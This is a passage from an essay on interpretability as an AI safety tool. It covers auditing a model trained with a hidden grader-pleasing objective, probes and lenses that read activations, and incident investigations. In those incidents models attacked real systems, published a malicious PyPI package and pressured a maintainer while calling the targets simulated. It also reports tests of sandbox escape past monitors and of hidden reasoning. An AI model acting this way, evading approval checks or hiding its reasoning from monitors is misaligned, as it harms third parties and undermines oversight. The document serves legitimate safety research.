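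An explanation can be longer than a paragraph, however. Nobody keeps the whole Linux kernel in mind, but programmers can find a fault by studying the relevant files. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend an alternative, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. This technique could hardly work unless something much simpler than the whole model strongly influenced its honesty. Their disagreement with Olah is therefore mostly about which parts to study. Their point about unusual cases applies to both approaches, since a pattern that controls honesty in ordinary conversation may not control it in a rare situation.

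A dangerous aim might also not yet correspond to any part of the model. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) quotes Hubinger's argument that a model which has never had an opportunity to seize power need not be planning to do so, just as a factory robot need not have a plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might still seize power if it got the chance, but an inspection before release would not reveal this plan because the model would not have formed it yet.

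### Finding the parts and naming them

When Amodei wrote the 2025 essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. He still would have bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and he said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first.

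Neel Nanda used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but rejects this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Although finding a mechanism for deception would be informative, failing to find one would be little evidence that the model has none. Nanda asks whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model, 99% or 99.99% before they could rule deception out.

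One commenter replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another objected that the best existing explanations covered only 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Running only part of a model can also make it much less capable, as happened with Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition. Nanda added that an explanation can preserve unwanted behaviour. For example, a sparse autoencoder passes on the exact strength of every feature, and later layers may use those numbers in ways that the features' labels don't describe.

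Some sceptics go further and argue that it could be impossible in principle to distinguish deception from harmless randomness in the weights. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that a network could contain a mechanism as well hidden as an encrypted message, but that training produces only learnable mechanisms, which are a special subset of the possible ones. This answers the claim of impossibility well, but it doesn't show that any existing method works.

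For the third premise, Olah had a theory about how readability changes as models improve. Very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent full concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. More capable models become clearer again. InceptionV1, for example, was more readable than AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Olah expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts might stay sharp but become alien to people. If so, the third premise is least secure for models beyond human level, the systems that worry people most.

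Hubinger suggests that a person with AI assistance might be able to keep up. AI systems can already label millions of features, but developers would have to trust these systems, which may confuse similar features, as Claude Opus 4.7 did.

Even a correct label may not show whether a part is dangerous. Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of a feature that responds to guns, which could belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous weapons. The example is part of a broader criticism of "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking them for dangerous ones. Charbel-Raphaël compares this approach to judging a molecule by its atoms.

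### A harmful plan from harmless parts

A thought experiment illustrates the problem with the fourth premise. Suppose a company tells an AI system to pay its bills as quickly as possible. A manager must approve any payment of $10,000 or more, which takes two days, while smaller payments go through in a minute each. The system has three parts. One lists ways to pay a bill, another uses past records to predict how long each will take, and the last picks the fastest. A fraudulent $30,000 bill arrives, which the manager would have refused.

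| Way to pay | Predicted time |
|---|---|
| One payment of $30,000 | 2 days |
| Four payments of $7,500 | 4 minutes |

The system pays the bill in four instalments, and the manager never sees it. All three parts are useful in honest bookkeeping, and none of them represents the manager, the fraud or the idea of avoiding a check. Someone who checked every part's label for deception would find none and approve the system.

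This is a serious objection to enumerative safety but not to the fourth premise. Someone who knew the three parts, how they connect and the company's approval rule could predict that the system would split any large bill, including ones nobody has tested, whenever approval took longer than the instalments. This also suggests leaving the manager's two days out of the predicted times as a remedy. The predicted time is then one minute for a single payment and four minutes for four instalments, so the system sends the bill to the manager.

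Such predictions are much harder for a real network. Ten thousand parts form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Only some parts matter at a time, so there are fewer combinations to check. The 205 pieces that a typical token needed in Bushnaq and colleagues' model form about 21,000 pairs. But the inspector also needs to know which facts about the outside world matter, as the approval rule did here. Charbel-Raphaël mentions a system that looks up a recipe book and follows it. The inspector can't tell from the network alone what such a system will do, because that depends on the book.

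Nanda raised a similar worry in reply to the commenter who wanted to run only the understood part of a model. Even if each of the model's many rules of thumb made sense on its own, Nanda did not know what might emerge from combining them.

Researchers can avoid some of this by starting with a suspicious action, such as the four instalments, and tracing which parts caused it. Nanda considers debugging strange behaviour a promising use of interpretability, partly because researchers can check the resulting hypotheses by other means. But someone must first notice the action or think of it, so the fourth premise is more plausible for explaining known incidents than for ruling out unknown ones.

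Some harmful plans would be easier to spot. A system that deceives people over many steps probably has to keep track of what they believe and what they would refuse, and researchers might find a part that does this. The thought experiment shows that a system can cause harm without such a part, but dangerous systems may still have one.

### From knowledge to a remedy

Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and their collaborators emphasise that understanding how a model works does not solve AI safety on its own, in a survey that the University of Oxford announced in November 2026. They propose judging explanations by their accuracy, completeness, consistency, testability and ease of understanding. An explanation could do well on all five and still leave developers unsure what to change.

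Olah mainly proposed using interpretability to audit models before release. If developers found that a model had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended aim, they would throw it away and try again. To measure progress, Olah's team used an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without seeing the network's errors.

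Hubinger notes that auditing works as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Developers could also cause this problem through training. Olah also proposed rewarding a model for reaching its answers in the right way, much as teachers ask students to show their work, but a model trained this way may learn to look right to the tools without changing its real method. Readings that developers never use in training should be more trustworthy, although discarding models until one passes an audit still mildly selects for passing.

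*Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes a more modest use, a detector that warns developers whenever a language model simulates a character with unwanted traits. Developers can ignore a "supervillain" warning while the model is writing a superhero comic, but if the warning appears while the model is planning a UN disarmament conference, they discard the text and start again. The detector has to catch nearly every case but can tolerate false alarms. This approach depends on the second and third premises only for a short list of traits, and doesn't require anyone to predict how all the parts of the model will interact.

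### Redirecting the search

John Wentworth made a bolder proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which is to find the place where an AI system represents its goal and put a better goal there. It assumes that the system contains a general-purpose search, a process that takes any goal and looks for a way to achieve it. It also assumes that the system's internal concepts roughly match human ones. Developers would then follow three steps:

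1. Find the system's concept of the aim they want it to have, such as doing what the user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it pursues that concept.

In CoinRun, this would mean finding the agent's concept of the coin and substituting it for whatever made the agent run to the right. Developers would set the aim directly instead of hoping that training had produced the intended one. They also wouldn't have to understand the rest of the network, which is one reason Charbel-Raphaël, a critic of most arguments for interpretability, calls the idea promising.

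Wentworth acknowledges that developers would still have to choose the right aim and express it in the system's own concepts. They would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, so that a half-formed search doesn't pursue the wrong aim. Wentworth would not want to try the method on a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong aim could be disastrous.

Commenters mostly doubted that trained systems would contain a suitable search. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it needs rules of thumb to find a few good candidates. If those rules suit the original goal, changing the goal may accomplish little. One commenter's example was Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on rules for judging which moves are likely to win. Those rules would be useless for collecting as many pawns as possible.

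Wentworth replied that some rules of thumb work for any goal. In a maze, a search program can estimate the length of a route by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight-line distance to the exit. If the exit is 3 metres east and 4 metres north, no route can be shorter than 5 metres, and the same calculation works for any destination. Wentworth also pointed to a colleague who had been asked to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, write moderation policies and ship books abroad by Christmas. The main critic accepted that a system could work this way, but expected trained systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training.

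Language models take on new tasks with every prompt, which supports Wentworth's view that a system can treat its goal as an input. This doesn't show that the goal has a single location or that the model's skills would work equally well for any other goal. Partial knowledge of a model is also of little use for the proposal to redirect its search, because nobody can redirect a search after finding only half of it. Partial knowledge is more useful in a debate between two AI systems, where one could help a human judge just by pointing out that the other is thinking about making pathogens.

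### Building AI from separate services

Developers could build AI from separate systems instead of searching for parts inside one large network. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that AI could become as capable as anyone wanted through a growing collection of services, without a single all-purpose agent. According to LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service performs a task within limits on its results, resources and time, whereas an agent may pursue open-ended goals indefinitely. A service might translate a document or design a component.

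Each service can remain unreadable inside, because developers control it from outside by limiting its size, the information it receives and what it retains between tasks. They can test each service separately and have independently developed services check each other's work. Drexler's proposal depends much less on the second and third premises, because developers know where the parts are and what each is for, but it still depends on the fourth.

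Splitting a system into separate services makes the interactions between its parts easier to inspect, but doesn't make them safe. If the three parts of the bill-paying system were separate services, each could pass its own tests and stay within its limits, and together they would still choose the four instalments. However, developers could record the messages between the services and see that the system had rejected the single payment because of a two-day wait.

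Drexler accepts that some combinations of stable components could behave badly in unexpected ways, but argues that this is inherently easier to prevent than misbehaviour by an agent that modifies itself. That seems right, since engineers can reproduce a fault in stable components, while a system that rewrites itself may have changed since they tested it. Drexler also says that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build.

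*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. This matters for safety because services adapted from the same model are likely to share its blind spots. A checker based on the same model as the planner is therefore less independent than Drexler had in mind.

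### The same knowledge can make AI more capable

Understanding how a model works can help developers make it more powerful as well as safer. Charbel-Raphaël expects improving capability to be easier, because developers have clear measures of it but not of safety. For example, Charbel-Raphaël says the main practical application of the logit lens, a technique that reads off a model's provisional answer at each layer, was a very similar method for making models run faster. Charbel-Raphaël also credits research on induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, with leading to better architectures.

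Olah agreed that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress but thought the benefits would outweigh this. Hubinger reports his reasoning that if designing models through understanding works better than automated trial and error, progress will speed up, but developers will also switch to building systems they understand, which is the main benefit. If it doesn't, Olah expected little acceleration, and auditing would still be useful.

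This link looks weaker than Olah suggests. A company can adopt a single trick that makes its models faster, as with the logit lens, and keep building them by trial and error. Richard Ngo objected to Charbel-Raphaël's whole approach, arguing that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants a complete plan before the research begins, but some of those possibilities could be harmful.

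### False assurance

An audit can also do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose one in ten models has a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit catches 60% of those models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 4.3% chance of having one. A developer who believes the audit catches 99% would estimate the chance at 0.1%, about 40 times too low, and might release a model they would otherwise have held back.

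Interpretability researchers have been overconfident before. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier, often look convincing. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 paper that found the maps barely changed when some of the network's layers had random values. They also describe a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. Charbel-Raphaël says that some safety research may mainly make the work of large AI companies look legitimate.

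Nanda's answer is to use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several. Suppose behavioural tests and internal inspection each miss 40% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are independent, 16% of dangerous models get past both. If they miss the same models, 40% get past both, and inspection makes people more confident without catching anything the tests missed. The value of interpretability as a safeguard therefore depends more on whether it catches problems that easier methods miss than on how much of a model it explains.

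## What interpretability has done in safety work

Researchers have tried interpretability on tasks that allow some comparison with easier methods. These tasks include finding an aim that colleagues had planted in a model and explaining why a commercial model attacked strangers' computers.

### An audit of a model with a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran a larger version of Olah's auditing game. One group of researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams had up to three days to find it.

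The objective concerned reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in these graders, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of the flaws and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The finished model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing graders rather than just a list of habits.

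Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

The three successful teams had both the model's weights and training documents that described the graders' flaws in plain English, so their success can't be credited to internal inspection alone. A team could find those documents by using an autoencoder to identify a feature for flawed graders and looking up the text that activated it, or by searching the text directly. The game therefore suggests that auditors need more than conversation with the model, but leaves open whether they need sparse autoencoders. Real training data is also less likely to describe the model's hidden aim.

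### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a narrower task, which was to recognise prompts with harmful intent. The competitor was a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from a network's activations. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

s = w · h + b

and flags the prompt if s is above zero. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The team compared probes that read all of a layer's activations with probes that read only a few autoencoder features. It tested them on familiar kinds of prompt and on unfamiliar ones, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards, since a filter has to work on attacks that nobody anticipated.

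In results published in March 2025, the autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes, which were almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even in the training data. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap with ordinary probes.

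Part of the explanation is that an autoencoder discards information. Ordinary probes also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when the team trained them on rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Suppose a layer's activations are (4, 0.5), and only the second number indicates harmful intent. An autoencoder that rebuilds them as (4, 0) has a squared error of about 1.5% of the original squared length, but it has removed all the information about harmful intent.

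Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that this was the wrong test. Anyone with labelled examples of harmful prompts already knows what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. The DeepMind team's experience gives this some support, because the features helped the team notice accidental patterns in its datasets. The reply is fair, but it defends sparse autoencoders only as a way to find unknown dangers, since a probe is more accurate and takes less compute when people can already label the danger. Researchers still have to show that the features reveal unknown dangers they would have missed by reading the data.

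### Translating activations into words

Some newer tools are meant to find unknown dangers by translating a network's activations into words, without dividing the network into modules or features.

One is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026 and which *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026) describes as cheap to run. It builds on the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer. That fails if the middle layers represent a concept in a different direction from the last layer. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when each number in the middle layer changes slightly. Averaging it over many positions in many texts gives one table, J_ℓ, for each layer ℓ. The lens then scores every word in the vocabulary:

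scores = U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and U is the matrix it uses to turn final activations into scores for words.

Suppose a model represents Texas as (1, 0) in a middle layer, and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the direction that promotes the word "Texas". The logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first swaps the two numbers, as the later layers do, and gives "Texas" a score of 1. A researcher could then see that Texas is the intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, even though the model never writes it.

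A few unusual positions can distort an average. If an activation has an effect of 1 at nine positions and −20 at a tenth, the average effect is −1.1, which has the wrong sign. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and computes a separate Jacobian for each group. It then learns a weight for each group, mostly discarding those with poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

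The lens may also show only some of what a model uses. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and altered Claude's representation of the language. Claude then answered a question about the passage with "Victor Hugo", a French writer, but still continued the passage in good Spanish. The alteration affected Claude's explicit answer but not its automatic use of the language. If harmful behaviour can be automatic in the same way, an auditor could read the lens correctly and still miss that behaviour.

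A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a paragraph describing a set of activations. One model writes the description and another tries to rebuild the activations from it, so training favours text that carries information about them, but NLAs still sometimes make things up. According to Bleeding Edge AI's *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026), Anthropic used NLAs to catch a version of Claude cheating on an evaluation. A commenter in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a discussion started by instagraham (2026), noted that Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, so outside researchers can try the method too.

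### Attacks on real systems

Explaining serious misbehaviour that nobody had planted was a harder test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to steal data from a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic relied on such statements when it described the incidents as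 closer to operational failures. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

Much of the evidence for this change of view came from experiments that did not use activations. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning showed clear recognition of signs that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise these signs, but rarely did so while pursuing its task.

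The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the malicious package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs. Its actions therefore depended much less on its stated belief than its reasoning implied.

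In another incident, the transcript alone showed most of the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Adding a business registration record had almost no effect on how often the model acted against the company. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate from about 69% of runs to 23%, and a firm instruction reduced it to zero.

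### What the activations added

Anthropic then checked whether the models' statements matched what their activations represented. It used NLAs and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

| Internal reading | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: words such as "perhaps", while its reasoning called the internet simulated (template lens) | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
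| Mythos 5: "this is real", while its reasoning called the internet simulated (NLA) | 44 of 234 actions | No control given |
| Mythos 5: rationalization, while it answered that its actions were harmless (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 answers | No control given |
| Internal research model: rationalization, while it continued after saying it would not attack real targets (NLA) | 10 of 210 answers | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

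The NLA readings of "this is real" are the most interesting because the surrounding text contained no such doubt. They suggest that Mythos 5 may have represented the truth while writing something else. But it's hard to say how surprising 44 cases are without knowing how often NLAs produce this description in ordinary situations.

The NLA's readings of rationalization are weaker evidence. Anthropic points out that a model that argues for continuing is already writing a justification, so the NLA may only have described the text. The last comparison in the table addresses this, but it may have been small. In 225 answers, the research model said it would not attack real targets, and it continued in all but 15 of them. If the comparison used only those 15, a signal that appears in 5% of answers would be absent from all of them about half the time by chance.

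Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience with them. The internal readings supported a conclusion that the other experiments had already made likely. They could hardly have settled the question, because nobody knows what Mythos 5 really "believed" and Anthropic could not check the readings against a right answer, as it could in the auditing game.

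Simple probes gave a much clearer signal, but on the easier question of whether a model was hacking. Anthropic's probes for dangerous hacking flagged more than 40% of actions in each of the three transcripts it tested. They also flagged many actions from before the models reached the public internet, because the exercise itself involved hacking, so the flags could not be used to tell whether an attack had stayed within the exercise.

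### A similar incident in a government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found that models had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations during one of its hacking challenges. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and this happened in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI says that this caused no real-world harm.

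AISI's researchers recreated the situation in simulations, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

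This agrees well with Anthropic's findings on the earlier incidents and is further evidence that investigators can discover a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its actions by studying its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sensible because nobody has to decide what the model believed.

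### When models write down less of their reasoning

All these investigations depended on long written reasoning, which future investigators may not have. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected.

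凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's tests of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

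In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The refusals fit this suggestion, but a monitor is needed for the times when a model does not refuse. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

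Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%, an improvement that required no interpretability tool. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model's written reasoning had not identified the harm, since its actions looked much like a normal exercise.

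Internal readings would be most useful in cases like the second, where the actions look routine and the reasoning is missing or unreliable. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything down must still represent the intermediate steps in its activations, and the Jacobian lens is designed to find such steps. The incident investigations give little reason to think current readings are accurate enough to use alone. Readings could also become less accurate if developers train models against internal monitors.

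## Whether full decomposition can keep up with larger models

Decomposition methods have worked best on small networks, but the models that worry people most are among the largest. A model with a trillion weights is about 15,000 times the size of the one that Bushnaq and colleagues divided into mechanisms. Researchers disagree about whether decomposition can work on models that large, and the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned to less ambitious work.

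### Four meanings of scale

As models grow, researchers have to limit the computation needed to find the parts, the number of parts, and the labour of interpreting them, while keeping the combined explanation accurate. A method can succeed at some of these and fail at others. The table gives some of the largest demonstrations so far.

| What has to scale | Demonstration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Dividing the weights of a 67-million-weight language model | About 10,000 pieces |
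| Number of parts | Feature dictionaries for two commercial Claude models | About 30 million features each |
| Labour | AI-written descriptions of every feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B | About 459,000 neurons |
| Accuracy | Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried |

The amount of computation depends heavily on the choice of parts. Neurons don't have to be searched for because the architecture defines them, so Cammarata could examine models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, and reports results similar to those for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Weight decomposition takes far more computation. The second network, which estimates the pieces needed for each token, had about 18 times as many weights as the part of the model it helped to explain. At that ratio, a trillion-weight model would need a second network with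 18 trillion weights. The ratio may fall as the method improves, but researchers will have to demonstrate this on much larger models.

People cannot interpret this many parts by hand. At five minutes each, 30 million features would take one person about 1,250 working years. A billion features, which Amodei thought even a small model might contain, would take more than 40,000.

Accuracy is the hardest of the four because errors accumulate. If an AI agent's task has 100 steps and the explanation of each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole explanation has a 37% chance of being right.

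### AI systems that label and test the parts

AI is the obvious source of labour. Transluce, a research organisation, produced the descriptions of Llama's neurons in 2024. Its system wrote several candidate descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activations. Transluce also produced the work in which Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits for verb agreement and state capitals, but those circuits do not explain long chains of reasoning.

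Newer systems also run experiments. The AI agents that Tigges and colleagues used could disable a neuron or change its input before describing it, and Cammarata hopes that agents will test many explanations of whole circuits. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes agents' ability to carry out some investigations by themselves as real progress.

This solves the problem of labour better than the problem of accuracy. If 95% of 30 million labels were right, 1.5 million would be wrong, and nobody would know which. The model's choice of "her" after "The princess lost" depended on 150 pieces of its weights. At the same accuracy, an average of seven or eight of those pieces would be mislabelled. Agents would need to predict what a whole group of pieces does on new inputs, and check those predictions, before the labels could form a trustworthy explanation.

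### Google DeepMind's change of course

Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a network's whole mechanism by taking it apart. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to pragmatic interpretability, which aims to solve specific safety problems using whatever internal evidence helps.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and deliberately chose the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector, v, a direction associated with being tested. They then subtracted it while the model worked:

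h′ = h − αv

Here h is a layer's list of activations and α sets the strength of the change. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which can also supply such directions, did no better than this single pair of prompts.

The researchers knew little about how Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, so the case is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful. It also shows a limit of partial understanding, because the subtraction may have changed something besides the model's recognition of tests, in which case part of the 8% would be a side effect. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

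The team wants researchers to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are experiments on current models that stand in for a problem with future ones. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and trying complicated ones only after those fail. The team says it would have learned faster about sparse autoencoders in 2024 if it had worked this way. Instead, it measured how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations with a given number of active features, without knowing how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. It now thinks researchers should judge full decomposition by its results on tasks too.

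Nanda and colleagues give several reasons why full decomposition still looks far out of reach. Reconstruction errors show no sign of going away. Models can compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes ablations hard to interpret. Agents work over many turns and use outside tools, so there is much more computation to explain than in a single answer. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Nanda and colleagues still call ambitious work one bet among several and do not want everyone to abandon it.

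### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

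Lindsey starts from what current safety work needs. People investigating incidents such as the attacks on real systems often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that read activations are therefore needed more urgently than when models reasoned mostly in writing.

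Nanda and colleagues also cite disappointment with what decomposition has achieved, while Anthropic's new agenda still includes substantial basic science, such as research on how models generalize from their training and how to describe their thinking at different levels of abstraction. The Anthropic team now emphasizes decomposition less but still aims to understand models, since a higher-level description need not start from a complete list of parts.

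### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper on sparse transformers, made the opposite case in the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Gao compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of printing out one value at a time and guessing the rest. Gao also argues that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. This concern is reasonable for the steering vector for Sonnet 4.5, since a later model might recognise tests in a way that the same procedure misses.

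*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how pragmatic researchers measure success. They do the extra work of looking inside a model but have to compete with methods that skip it. The projects that survive are the ones that outperform those methods, whether or not they produce any understanding. The essay gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that does neither, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes the description may make things up.

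This is a fair criticism of tests that measure only control over a model, but a proxy task can also measure understanding. Nanda and colleagues suggest asking researchers to find a goal that others have planted in a model, or to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. They also accept that a proxy can mislead, since a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss real strategic deception.

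A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thinks, like Ngo, that the uses of major breakthroughs are very hard to foresee, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin limited to plans they expected to work within ten years. But this gives no particular reason to expect decomposition to be the breakthrough.

### Goodfire and its work for OpenAI

Goodfire pursues several of these strategies at once. Its *On optimism for interpretability* argues that developers can build understandable frontier AI systems before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire's researchers disagree about which parts of a network are best to study. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights, partly because they hope to predict how a model will handle unfamiliar kinds of input. Cammarata studies neurons directly, and would rather researchers ran many quick experiments on them than designed better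 ways to extract features.

Goodfire also does work that Google DeepMind would call pragmatic. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it efficiently while a model is running. These probes don't require a list of the model's other parts. In practice, one organisation can pursue both approaches, which compete mainly for researchers and money.

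On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the work and links to Goodfire's announcement. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its software to analyse models' internals. The researchers will mainly monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. The work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

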